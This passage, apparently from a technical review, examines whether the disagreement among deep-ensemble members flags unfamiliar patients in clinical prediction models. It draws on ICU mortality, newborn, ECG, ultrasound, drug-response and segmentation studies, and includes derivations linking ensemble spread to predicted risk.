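Newborns differ from adults on the measurements that a mortality model uses. A heart rate of 140 is ordinary for a newborn but alarming for a resting adult, and newborns have much lower blood pressure. This would explain both why the detectors worked and why the predictions were so bad. Most models had a task AUROC between 0.34 and 0.38 on newborns, so they tended to give lower risks to the babies who died than to those who survived. A warning was justified, but newborns are a far-OOD group for a model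 of adult patients, and a hospital can recognise them by their date of birth.

For several of the groups that the detectors missed, the lack of a warning would have done little harm, because the ensemble predicted deaths among men and Black patients about as well as among patients in general, and better among planned admissions.

### Emergency patients

Ulmer and colleagues use emergency and urgent admissions as a cautionary example. They trained the models on planned admissions only, so that these patients would be unfamiliar. The models were barely better than guessing at recognising emergency patients as OOD. Task AUROCs on these patients fell to between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with 0.847 for the plain ensemble on the full population. A hospital whose ICU had taken only planned surgical cases, and then began to admit emergencies, would get clearly worse predictions without a warning. Ulmer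 and colleagues add that staff would notice only after the model had made wrong predictions for a number of patients.

The difference between the two kinds of patient may not explain the whole drop. At a death rate of 3.4%, the 2,840 planned stays include about 97 deaths, and the researchers needed some of those for validation and testing. A model trained on so few deaths will be weaker in general. The cause of the drop makes no difference to the hospital, because an ensemble should also warn when its members were trained on too few deaths to assess a sick patient.

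### Why the earlier study was more hopeful

Meijerink and colleagues got the opposite result for emergency patients, the group their ensemble detected best. Detection was worse than chance for planned admissions and close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5) for most other groups. The ensemble's uncertainty tended to be higher for groups on which its task AUROC was lower. Meijerink and colleagues concluded that an ensemble may miss unfamiliar patients in general and still flag the ones that matter most.

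The two studies used the same intensive-care stays but built their models differently. Meijerink and colleagues used 17 measurements and 714 features, and each of their five networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, while those of Ulmer and colleagues had one layer of 30. Meijerink and colleagues' only warning score for the ensemble was the entropy of the average prediction, so they did not test the spread between members. They also weighted the training loss so that each death counted as much as several survivors, to stop the networks from concentrating on the majority who live. Ulmer and colleagues describe no such weighting.

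With this weighting, entropy tends to be higher for sicker patients. If *w* is the weight on a death, the weighting multiplies a patient's predicted odds of dying by roughly *w*. For networks trained on planned admissions, *w* would be about 28, because 28 patients survived for each one who died. A planned patient with a true risk of 0.5% then gets a prediction of about 12%, with an entropy of 0.38. An emergency patient with a true risk of 5% gets about 60%, with an entropy of 0.67. The emergency patient's entropy is higher because they are sicker, and it would be higher even if the networks had been trained on thousands of similar patients.

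The same reasoning explains the failure on planned admissions. These patients have lower risks than the emergency patients in the training data, so their predictions lie further from 50% and have lower entropy.

Differences in risk do not explain everything, though. Ulmer and colleagues also tested entropy on emergency patients who were just as sick and found almost no signal. Neither study changed one design choice at a time, so it is unclear why their results differ. A hospital would also have to make these choices, and a warning that appears or disappears depending on them is hard to rely on.

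Meijerink and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty identifies bad predictions among ordinary test patients. They removed the patients with the least certain predictions step by step and recalculated the task AUROC for the rest. The AUROC improved with the weighting, and the ensemble's entropy helped more than a single network's. It got worse without the weighting, because the most certain predictions were nearly all for survivors. They think a clinic is unlikely to want to discard more than 20% of its predictions, and at that level the ensemble's advantage was small. They suggest that a single network's uncertainty may be a reasonable choice in practice.

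### One database against the other

In their third test, Ulmer and colleagues trained the models on one database and treated every patient in the other as OOD. This should be an easy case, because the two sets of patients hardly overlap when plotted together. Density-based detectors did best whichever database was used for training.

Among the neural methods trained on MIMIC-III, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop stood out in recognising eICU patients as unfamiliar, and the bootstrapped ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better than the rest. When the researchers trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-III, the good scores disappeared. They attribute these scores to peculiarities of the training data and of the particular weights the models ended up with.

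A score can detect unfamiliar patients when a network is trained on one database and tested on another, but fail when the databases are swapped. Suppose that eICU patients' data raise a network's logit by 1 compared with MIMIC-III patients' data, and that each network adjusts to the death rate of its own patients. The network trained on MIMIC-III gives its own typical patient a logit of −2, or a risk of 12%, and the typical eICU patient −1, or 27%. The eICU patient has the higher entropy, so detection works. The network trained on eICU also gives its own typical patient −2, but the same-sized shift now lowers the logit, so the typical MIMIC-III patient gets −3, or 5%. That patient has the lower entropy, and the detection AUROC falls below 0.5.

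The mortality models transferred well between the databases, so detecting the change of database would not have protected anyone in this case. The plain ensemble predicted mortality with an AUROC of 0.87 in both directions of transfer. The anchored ensemble, one of the two methods that stood out in recognising eICU patients, had an AUROC of 0.88 on those patients.

### Adults against newborns in 2026

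In a more recent test, Toure and Stephens compared confidence directly with spread. They trained an ensemble of five networks to predict death in 40,406 adult stays from MIMIC-III, using 44 features, then scored 4,490 other adult stays and 5,357 newborn stays. About 8% of the adults and 1.1% of the newborns died. The researchers replaced the newborns' ages with the adult average before scoring, so the newborns could be recognised only from other data, such as vital signs and laboratory values.

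| Score | Detection AUROC | Newborns' average score divided by adults' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − highest class probability | 0.701 | 1.68 |
| Variance, summed over both classes | 0.750 | 2.72 |
| Mutual information | 0.752 | 2.32 |
| Per-class score, summed over both classes | 0.753 | 2.31 |

By the paper's definitions, the highest class probability in the first row comes from the members' averaged prediction, not from a single network. So the comparison shows that the ensemble's spread separated newborns from adults better than its average did, by about 0.05. It does not show what a hospital would gain by training five networks instead of one.

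The variance result also applies to the ensemble standard deviation, s, because with two classes the summed variance is 2s², which ranks patients in the same order.

The per-class score is Toure and Stephens's own proposal. It gives each class *k* a share of the disagreement,

C_k = s_k² / (2m_k)

where m_k is the average probability of the class and s_k² its variance across the members. Dividing by m_k stops the score from vanishing for rare classes, whose variance is necessarily small. For a mortality model the two shares add up to s² / [2m(1 − m)], the approximation to mutual information derived earlier. The two scores should therefore rank patients almost identically, and a gap of 0.001 is what one would expect.

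Of the three disagreement scores in the table, variance had the largest ratio between newborns and adults but the lowest AUROC. Toure and Stephens found the same pattern with a Bayesian network. In their plot of its scores, most patients in both groups had a variance near zero, and both groups had a long tail of high values. Such a tail can raise the newborns' average even when the typical newborn scores no higher than the typical adult.

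Toure and Stephens split the score by class, but the result was of little use to a hospital. With the Bayesian network, the survival share was 2.15 times as high for newborns as for adults, and the death share only 1.30 times as high. They attribute this difference to the network predicting almost no risk of death for newborns, which shrinks the variance of that probability. Their averages don't fit this explanation. The summed variance was 1.7 times as high for newborns, and with two classes half of it belongs to death. The average of 1 minus the highest probability was also higher for newborns, at 0.32 against 0.25, so the typical prediction was nearer to 50% for newborns than for adults.

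### How much the result depends on the training run

The ensemble results in the table come from one trained ensemble, and the disagreement scores differ in AUROC by 0.003 or less. In a test of this size, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.005 from patient sampling alone. The differences between scores are more stable than that, because scores computed on the same patients tend to have correlated errors, but a second ensemble trained from new random weights could still reverse the ranking.

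Retraining an ensemble can change its AUROC far more than choosing another score. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran the same task five times with several methods, using mutual information to separate newborns from adults. The five-member ensemble's average detection AUROC was 0.738, with a standard deviation of 0.061 between runs. That standard deviation is about 30 times the AUROC gap between variance and mutual information. A hospital that trained one such ensemble could easily end up with a detection AUROC of 0.68 or 0.80, and it would not know which without a group of known OOD patients.

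The advantage of spread over confidence is better supported. Toure and Stephens repeated that comparison five times with a low-rank Bayesian network, which saves memory by building each weight matrix from two much thinner ones. Detection AUROC averaged 0.688 for the network's highest class probability and 0.802 for its mutual information, with standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.004. Xia and Bouganis found the reverse on images, where mutual information did worse than a single network's confidence.

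The ensemble also ranked in the middle in the repeated runs. Mutual information reached 0.802 with the low-rank network, 0.770 with an ordinary Bayesian network, and 0.634 with SWAG, which samples networks from around one trained solution. The ensemble scored higher than SWAG and lower than the low-rank network, but both differences are within two of the ensemble's standard deviations. The low-rank network may have had an advantage unrelated to its design, because the comparison of scores used 512 of its predictions per patient and only five from the ensemble, which give a noisy estimate of spread.

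A single network has a detection AUROC of exactly 0.500 in the repeated runs. Mutual information measures disagreement between networks, so with only one network it is zero for every patient. This AUROC therefore doesn't measure the network's confidence.

The low-rank network detected newborns better than the ensemble on average, but it was worse at predicting death. Its AUROC on that task was 0.895, compared with 0.922 for a single network and 0.929 for the ensemble. On two tasks outside medicine, recognising weather and pollution data from another city and telling news text from film reviews, the ensemble detected OOD inputs slightly better than the low-rank network did. The ensemble's lower average on newborns may therefore be due more to these patients than to ensembles in general.

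An AUROC of 0.75 is modest for patients as different from adults as newborns are. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the adults would flag only about a quarter of the newborns.

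## Does the spread measure unfamiliarity or the predicted risk?

The newborns in Toure and Stephens's test had a higher spread than the adults, but the newborns' predicted risks were also closer to 50% on average. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities tends to be larger around 50% than near 0% or 100%, so some of the newborns' extra spread may come from their predicted risk alone. If the spread depended only on the predicted risk, a hospital could get the same information from a single network.

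### Discarding half of the patients

Lindenmeyer and colleagues examined this question with the 33 transformers mentioned earlier, which predicted death in hospital on MIMIC-III, the same task as in the two 2020 studies. They were the best models from a search over network sizes, so they differed in architecture as well as in starting weights. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.868 for predicting death, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

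The researchers gave each patient three scores, removed the half of the patients with the highest values of one score, and recalculated the task AUROC for the rest. If a score identifies patients unlike those in the training data, the AUROC should rise.

| Score | Change in task AUROC | Change after removing the link with predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | +0.075 | – |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.014 |
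| Spread of the logits | −0.056 | +0.006 |

Mutual information seems to work, but entropy, which does not measure disagreement, works better. Discarding patients can raise the task AUROC without any information about which patients are unfamiliar. For example, a model might correctly predict the risks of four equally large groups of patients, at 5%, 40%, 60% and 95%. Its AUROC is 0.86. Discarding the two middle groups raises it to 0.95, because the remaining patients are easy to tell apart. Discarding the two outer groups lowers it to 0.60. The predictions are correct for every group, so these changes come entirely from which risks remain.

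When Lindenmeyer and colleagues plotted their scores against the predicted risk, mutual information was highest at intermediate risks and fell towards 0% and 100%, much like entropy, while the logit spread was highest at the extremes. Discarding the patients with the highest mutual information therefore removed the hard cases, and discarding those with the highest logit spread removed the easy ones.

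To separate disagreement from predicted risk, they sorted patients into bins by predicted probability and replaced the disagreement scores in each bin with evenly spaced values in the same order. A patient with a 2% risk and more ensemble disagreement than 90% of the patients in the same bin then got the same score as a patient with a 50% risk and the same rank in their own bin. Discarding the half of patients with the highest scores now removed about half of every bin, so the mix of risks stayed the same and only the disagreement could change the AUROC.

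The gain from mutual information fell from 0.056 to 0.014, and the loss from the logit spread turned into a gain of 0.006. For comparison, the ensemble's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.011 across the eight test splits. In a second model, a transformer with two Bayesian layers, the gain from mutual information also fell, from 0.037 to 0.002. The researchers conclude that disagreement selected patients almost at random once they had removed the effect of predicted risk.

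### Better predictions where the ensemble disagreed more

Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison on prostate cancer in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation in clinical decision support* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025). They used records of 7,664 men diagnosed with the disease during a large American screening trial. The task was to predict death from the cancer within 13 years, which happened to 536 of the men (7%), using 34 features, including tumour stage, treatment and smoking habits.

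The ensemble had 500 networks that differed only in their starting weights, so sampling error in the spread is negligible, unlike in an ensemble of five. The task AUROC was 0.857, and predicted and observed risks differed by about one percentage point on average. The measure of epistemic uncertainty was the variance of the logits, chosen to give a score that did not depend on the average prediction.

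The researchers then sorted the men by this variance and calculated the average cross-entropy loss in a sliding window covering a third of them. The loss fell as the variance rose, so the predictions were better for the men on whom the ensemble disagreed more. A Bayesian network showed the same reversal. Both models often had high variance for predictions near 0% or 100%.

The predicted risk can explain this too. If a model predicts 1% for a group and 1% of them die, the average loss is 0.056. If it predicts 30% and 30% die, the loss is 0.61. Any score that is high for men with a very low risk will select men with a low loss, however many similar men the training data contain.

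Rare patients in patient records may also have outcomes that are hard to predict, so Blattmann and colleagues built a toy dataset that separates these two properties. It has two inputs and two possible outcomes. The outcome probability changes steadily along one input, and the density of training points changes steadily along the other. A good measure of unfamiliarity should vary with the density but not with the outcome probability. The test points cover the whole area evenly, so sparse regions count as much as dense ones.

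The ensemble's logit variance was only weakly related to the density of the training data. It was strongly related to p(1 − p), which measures how mixed the outcomes are, and was highest where nearly all outcomes were the same. By contrast, the variance of the SNGP, a network built so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, rose where training points were sparse and hardly responded to the mix of outcomes.

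### Why the logit variance depends on the risk

Blattmann and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss function causes the effect. Suppose n training patients have identical inputs and a fraction q of them died. If the network gives them all the logit z, their total cross-entropy loss is

L(z) = n [ln(1 + e^z) − qz]

The slope of this function is n(p − q), where p is the predicted risk. The loss is therefore lowest when the prediction equals the observed death rate. Its curvature, which determines how quickly the loss rises on either side of the minimum, is

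L″(z) = n p(1 − p)

The curvature of the log loss as a function of the logit is largest at a risk of 50% and approaches zero as the risk nears 0% or 100%. For a group with a death rate of 50%, a network that gives a logit of −1 instead of 0 adds 0.120 to the average loss per patient. For a group with a death rate of 0.7%, giving −6 instead of −5 adds only 0.0025. The same error in the logit therefore raises the loss almost 50 times more in the first group, so ensemble members can disagree more about the second group's logit with little increase in the loss.

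Under the Bayesian reading, a logit is plausible in proportion to e^(−L(z)). Near the minimum this is a bell curve, and its variance is one divided by the curvature:

v ≈ 1 / [n p(1 − p)]

This approximation ignores any penalty on large weights. Blattmann and colleagues give only the proportionality to 1/[p(1 − p)], but a hospital cares about n because it is the number of similar patients.

The earlier conversion from logits to probabilities then gives the variance of the probabilities:

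s² ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × v = p(1 − p) / n

Mutual information is approximately s² divided by 2p(1 − p), as derived earlier, so

mutual information ≈ 1 / (2n)

The predicted risk drops out, leaving only the number of similar patients. The table applies the formulas to two risks and two group sizes.

| Predicted risk | Similar training patients | Logit variance | Ensemble standard deviation | Mutual information |
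|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0.253 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 400 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.0013 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |

The logit variance is higher for the patient with a 1% predicted risk and 1,600 similar patients than for the patient with a 50% predicted risk and only 400, although the second patient is less familiar. The ensemble standard deviation has the opposite problem, because it is higher for the 50% patient with 1,600 similar patients than for the 1% patient with 400. Mutual information ranks all four correctly, with higher values for the two patients who have only 400 similar patients.

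Lindenmeyer and colleagues found that mutual information falls towards the extremes of predicted risk, although in theory it should be flat. They point out that the conversion from logits to probabilities compresses differences near 0% and 100%, so the members' logits would have to diverge much more there to produce the same mutual information. The real networks' logits diverged less than the formula for v requires.

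A penalty on large weights, which the formula ignores, would have this effect because it discourages extreme logits even where the data barely constrain them. Suppose it adds 10 to the curvature for every group of patients. With 400 similar patients, the curvature from the data is 100 at a risk of 50% and about 4 at a risk of 1%, so the penalty matters little at 50% but outweighs the data at 1%. The logit variance is then about eight times higher at 1% than at 50%, instead of 25 times, and mutual information is about three times lower, instead of equal, which reproduces both observed patterns. Blattmann and colleagues are therefore probably right that switching from logits to probabilities doesn't solve the problem in practice, although their formula alone would suggest that mutual information does.

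### A number of similar patients

Medical statisticians have used the same relationship to express uncertainty in a form that patients might understand. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, turn the variance of a predicted risk into the number of similar patients who would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = p(1 − p) / s²

One study calculated effective sample sizes for predictions from regression models of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The data covered 1,214 patients, of whom 28 arrived in shock. In a logistic regression with age and shock as predictors, the effective sample size for patients in shock was between 22 and 56. It would be misleading to tell a patient in shock that the prediction rests on 1,214 people.

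The effective sample size (n_eff) is unreliable when the predicted risk is very low. Younger patients were rare in the data, but some of them had larger effective sample sizes than patients of average age, and a few values exceeded the 1,214 patients in the dataset. Thomassen and colleagues note that extreme extrapolation can push the predicted risk toward 0% or 100%, which makes n_eff grow without limit. Mutual information in the transformers correspondingly falls toward zero, since n_eff is roughly one divided by twice the mutual information. An unusual patient with a predicted risk near zero can therefore look well supported even after the correction.

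### What the two studies leave open

Both groups conclude that ensembles cannot reliably recognise out-of-distribution patients, but neither tested this directly. They trained and tested on patients from the same source and did not withhold any patient group. If nearly all the test patients resembled the training patients, even a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would have found few to discard, and the AUROC would have changed little. The toy dataset is a closer test, but its sparse regions still lie within the range of the training data.

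Abe and colleagues partly fill this gap. They compared ID and OOD images with equal member uncertainty and found almost no difference in variance. With two outcomes, each member's uncertainty depends mainly on the predicted risk, so their comparison is close to the binning step, applied to inputs that really were OOD. Toure and Stephens, by contrast, found that the spread detected newborns better than the highest class probability did, which suggests that the spread does measure unfamiliarity. However, they did not compare newborns and adults at the same predicted risk, and the two measures can rank patients differently even when neither contains information about unfamiliarity.

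The two clinical studies also share authors and an institute, and Blattmann and colleagues describe their results as evidence rather than a final ranking of methods. The case that spread depends on predicted risk is strong, because the dependence follows from the mathematics and appears in both data sets. It is much less certain whether spread still helps identify unfamiliar patients after correcting for risk.

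### Can uncertainty be split into two parts?

Clinicians would like a score that is high when the model lacks relevant data and unaffected by how hard outcomes are to predict. Researchers disagree about whether mutual information and the ensemble members' average entropy separate these two sources of uncertainty.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the members predict a risk of 0% and the other half 100%, but is only 0.28 when the predictions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a common way to represent knowing nothing. They also object that mutual information changes when the same spread is centered on a different risk. It is 0.04 for predictions spread evenly between 30% and 70%, and 0.08 for those between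 45% and 85%.

The second objection depends on what counts as equal ignorance. If it means an equally wide range of predicted risks, mutual information fails and the variance of the probabilities passes. If it means an equal number of similar patients, the formulas above show that mutual information passes and the variance fails, because the same number of patients gives a narrower range near 0% than near 50%. The number of similar patients seems the better standard for deciding whether a patient is unfamiliar.

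Wimmer and colleagues also question treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A model that has seen no data should have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, which would leave no aleatoric uncertainty in the total even if the outcome is random. In their experiments, aleatoric estimates from ensembles of ten networks were usually higher with less training data, although aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on the amount of data. When they trained an ensemble to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed it irregular polygons, both estimates rose. Part of the signal that an input is unfamiliar can therefore end up in the aleatoric score, which agrees with Xia and Bouganis's finding that mutual information subtracts much of the useful signal.

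Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that the two estimates are nearly interchangeable in practice. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce a range of predictions, including deep ensembles. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Scores not based on disagreement were often the best at detecting corrupted images.

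de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that a correlation doesn't show that the split has failed, since the true quantities may be correlated too. They changed one source of uncertainty at a time instead. Training on between 1% and 100% of the data should affect only epistemic uncertainty, and randomly swapping labels should affect only aleatoric uncertainty. In most of their tests neither estimate was completely separate from the other. Ensembles of ten did best, as they had in an earlier comparison, Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. When de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information followed the amount of data and ignored the label noise, while the aleatoric estimate still responded to both.

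This is the best evidence that mutual information behaves roughly like 1/(2n). But it concerns averages over a whole test set as the training set's size changes, while a warning score has to distinguish between individual patients given one fixed training set.

### More data of the same kind may not help

Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could reduce is a problem for out-of-distribution patients, because the reduction depends on which data are added. Suppose a hospital has treated only adults, and a new disease is either always or never fatal in children, with equal odds. Adding adult records can't settle which is true, so a child's mutual information stays at its maximum of 0.693 nats. Observing the outcome of one child with the disease would reduce it to zero.

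*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses an example with this structure to prove that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual measure, mutual information. All of the child's uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, yet more data from the same source never reduces it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from the kind that only data from elsewhere can remove. The uncertainty about an OOD patient is often of the second kind, so a hospital that responds to flags by collecting more of its usual records may gain nothing.

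Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement need not match the true mutual information. In one experiment the true value was 0.368 throughout, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, as they all learned the same hedged prediction. This case applies to models that train on many simulated data sets. For a linear model with more weights than training examples, which is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, Young shows that the variance of the predictions for an input x is

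α² × ‖Px‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data. A developer who doubles α quadruples every score without changing anything the model has learned. The order of the patients stays the same, however, and Px is zero for inputs that combine the training inputs. In this simplified case, disagreement can still detect an unfamiliar patient, but its size has no meaning of its own. A hospital therefore can't read an ensemble's spread as a literal number of similar patients.

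An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds also misses other reasons a prediction might be wrong. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reports on 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, applied to the same 100 patients. Variation due to limited sample size shrank considerably with more training data, but variation due to modelling choices and to differences in populations and measurement procedures remained large, even among models that performed well overall.

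Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, suggest giving up the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how much a model's uncertainty would shrink with unlimited data, and show that this estimate can be far off even in simple problems with exact Bayesian inference. Mutual information can still help choose which data to collect next, because for that it only needs to indicate what the model would learn from one more example. They recommend starting from the decision at hand and checking the score against real outcomes.

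### Comparing patients with similar predicted risks

A hospital can remove most of the effect of predicted risk by comparing each patient's spread only with that of past patients at about the same predicted risk. It takes past patients who were not in the training data, sorts them by predicted risk, and divides them into groups of equal size. It then sets a separate detection threshold for each group, for example at the group's 95th percentile of spread.

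Suppose the threshold for the standard deviation is 0.008 among patients with predicted risks around 2% and 0.07 among patients with predicted risks around 45%. A new patient with a predicted risk of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.012 gets a flag, and one with a predicted risk of 45% and a standard deviation of 0.04 does not. A single threshold of 0.03 would flag only the second patient.

The choice of score matters much less after this step. The standard deviation, the logit variance and mutual information differ mainly by factors of p(1 − p), which are nearly constant within a narrow group, so they rank its patients almost identically. But the groups can't be too narrow, because each needs enough patients to set its threshold. With 2,000 past patients in ten groups, each 95% threshold depends on the ten highest scores in its group. In a ward where few patients die, the highest-risk group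 will also span a wide range of predicted risks, so its scores will still partly depend on predicted risk.

Developers can test the adjusted score before relying on it by leaving a patient group out of training, as Ulmer and colleagues did, and calculating the detection AUROC with and without the adjustment. If the adjustment lowers the AUROC from 0.75 to about 0.5, the original score was separating the patients by their predicted risk. The original score can still be useful, for instance when a ward starts to admit much sicker patients, but staff could see the same change by tracking the average prediction of a single network.

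## Does it work better on medical images and signals?

Ensembles have detected unfamiliar medical images and heart tracings more often than unfamiliar intensive-care patients. But most of the gain over a single network comes from averaging the members' predictions, and the members' disagreement adds to it only in some studies.

### The network's task affects what it can detect

Ulmer and colleagues suspected that a mortality network misses unfamiliar patients who differ mainly in features that barely help predict death. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested a similar idea on fetal ultrasound by keeping the images the same and changing what the networks learned to predict. Using 8,963 images from one collection, they trained networks to identify the part of the fetus shown (abdomen, brain, thigh bone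 or chest), the scanner model, the type of ultrasound image, or the mother's weight group. For each of these four tasks, they trained ResNet-50 networks with eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds, for 160 models in total.

They then scored two kinds of OOD image. Some showed the same four body parts but came from another site or from African clinics with less advanced scanners. Others showed different views of the fetus. Berger and colleagues had similarly tested unfamiliar anatomy in 2021, using chest X-rays with fractures as OOD images for a classifier trained only to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs.

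Networks trained to identify the scanner detected the change of site and image quality better than the other networks did, with almost every uncertainty method. Networks trained to identify body parts, the kind a clinic would use, were by far the best at detecting different views from the original collection. The scanner networks were slightly better at detecting different views from the other site, perhaps because staff there had used other probes or settings for some of the images.

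The experiment shows directly that the choice of task changes detection. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the features a model learns from each task, such as texture and noise for the scanner task, but they did not examine those features.

They also let the body-part classifier decline to answer when a score was high, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images. Scores from the body-part networks worked better here than those from the scanner networks. This second test measures failure detection, which means identifying wrong predictions, whether or not the input is OOD. An image from a new scanner can be easy to classify, so a good OOD detector may be a poor failure detector.

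The results are less informative about deep ensembles because the "ensemble" among the eight methods was a single ResNet-50 with several output layers, and its score was entropy, not the spread among members.

### Spread and confidence on heart tracings

*Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification* (Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) compares spread with single-model confidence on the same electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers used a Chinese collection of 6,871 recordings, 80% of them for training. Because a patient can have several diagnoses at once, their network gives a separate yes-or-no probability for each of nine diagnoses. This makes it more like nine small mortality models than a classifier that must choose one class. The researchers calculated each uncertainty score for every diagnosis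 and added up the nine results.

The researchers compared a single network with Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, a bootstrapped ensemble and a Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around one network's trained weights. Both ensembles had 15 members. The OOD recordings came from Germany and showed either heart attacks (2,214 recordings) or enlarged or thickened heart chambers (1,553 recordings). Neither condition was among the nine diagnoses, and they removed any recording that also had a known diagnosis. The ID group was 687 Chinese test recordings.

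| Score | Detection AUROC, heart attacks | Detection AUROC, enlarged or thickened chambers |
|---|---|---|
| One network, highest probability | 0.758 | 0.702 |
| One network, entropy | 0.767 | 0.703 |
| Deep ensemble, highest probability of the average | 0.781 | 0.752 |
| Deep ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.794 | 0.764 |
| Deep ensemble, variance | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.751 | 0.787 |
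| Monte Carlo dropout, variance | 0.645 | 0.648 |

The ensemble's variance had a higher AUROC than one network's confidence, by 0.020 for heart attacks and 0.088 for enlarged chambers. Averaging explains all of the gain for heart attacks, because the averaged prediction's confidence was 0.023 better than the single network's. For enlarged chambers, averaging added 0.050 and variance another 0.038. With this many recordings, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so the 0.038 is probably not sampling noise. Retraining the ensemble could still change it, as happened with the newborns in MIMIC-III. The bootstrapped ensemble's variance gave nearly the same results, 0.783 and 0.793.

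With no extra training, the network's dropout variance was much worse than its ordinary confidence, so dropout could not replace 15 separate networks.

The OOD recordings differed from the ID ones in country as well as in diagnosis, and a detector could have responded to either. Another result in the same study helps to separate the two. Barandas and colleagues set a variance threshold that flagged 15% of the training recordings, then applied it elsewhere:

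| Recordings | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Chinese test set | 20.7% |
| American test set | 38.5% |
| German test set | 31.7% |
| German heart attacks | 63.4% |
| German enlarged or thickened chambers | 66.6% |

The German test set contains the nine known diagnoses, sometimes together with others. Its flag rate was higher than the Chinese test set's but only half the rate for recordings with unknown conditions, so the unknown conditions must have contributed much of the signal. About a third of the recordings with unknown conditions still went unflagged.

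Excluding the flagged recordings also removed errors. The F1 score, which combines the share of true diagnoses the model finds with the share of its diagnoses that are right, rose from 0.856 to 0.915 on the Chinese test set and from 0.736 to 0.844 on the American set. The American result was then close to the model's performance on data from its original source.

### Spread that grows with the size of the shift

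The most favourable result for ensembles comes from a task that predicts a number rather than a class. Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026), in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, predicted how strongly a drug acts on cancer cells from the activity of 2,089 genes and the drug's chemical structure. Most of the cells came from cell lines, which laboratories have grown for years from a patient's tumour. The ensemble had ten networks, each with its own random starting weights and resample of the training data. Each network predicted a value and the noise around it, and the variance of the ten predicted values measured disagreement.

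The researchers tested real shifts by training the networks on one large drug screen and predicting on others, leaving out any cell line used in training.

- The mildest shift changed the cell lines and the screen but kept the same source of gene measurements. The models barely detected it, with an AUROC of about 0.6.
- The next used leukaemia cells taken directly from patients and measured in another laboratory. All the models flagged this shift.
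- The strongest used an older technology for measuring gene activity, as well as different cells. Every model detected it except the single network that relied on its own noise estimate.

Prediction errors rose with the uncertainty. A hospital would therefore get a warning about a change of laboratory equipment, which is common, but little warning about a purely biological difference between patients.

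The single network's failure is the clearest evidence in this group of studies for training several networks. Its noise estimate describes how much the response varies among familiar cells, so nothing in its training makes the estimate rise on unfamiliar ones. On familiar data, however, the extra networks made little difference in identifying errors. Among the 10% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty, the mean squared error was 0.077 for the single network and 0.084 for the ensemble, compared with about 0.24 for all predictions.

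The type of output may help explain the good detection. A predicted drug response has no upper or lower limit, so the members' predictions can keep moving apart far from the training data. The same is true of logits but not of probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Iversen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results also give a reason for caution. Their simplest model, a Bayesian linear model, was among the most sensitive to small artificial changes in the inputs, but it made by far the worst predictions and its uncertainty was almost unrelated to its errors.

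### Five seeds or five folds

In medical image segmentation, researchers often get an ensemble as a by-product of cross-validation. The widely used software nnU-Net, for example, trains five networks by five-fold cross-validation and averages their outlines. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 segmentation studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation, so the networks in their ensembles differed in training data as well as in random seed.

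Leaving a different fold out of each network's training could affect the disagreement score. If only a few training scans show a rare condition and most of them fall into the same fold, the network that skipped that fold will have seen hardly any, and it may disagree with the other four on a new patient with the condition. Kirscher and colleagues regard this as contamination, because the disagreement comes from missing examples rather than from uncertainty given all the data. A hospital that wants warnings about patients with rare conditions might welcome the disagreement.

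To measure the effect, they trained both kinds of ensemble, with five members each and otherwise identical settings, on 19 MRI scans, 89 CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina. Several experts had outlined the structures in each image. The two ensembles' outlines were almost equally accurate. On familiar images, their Dice scores, which are 1 when two outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap, differed by at most 0.006.

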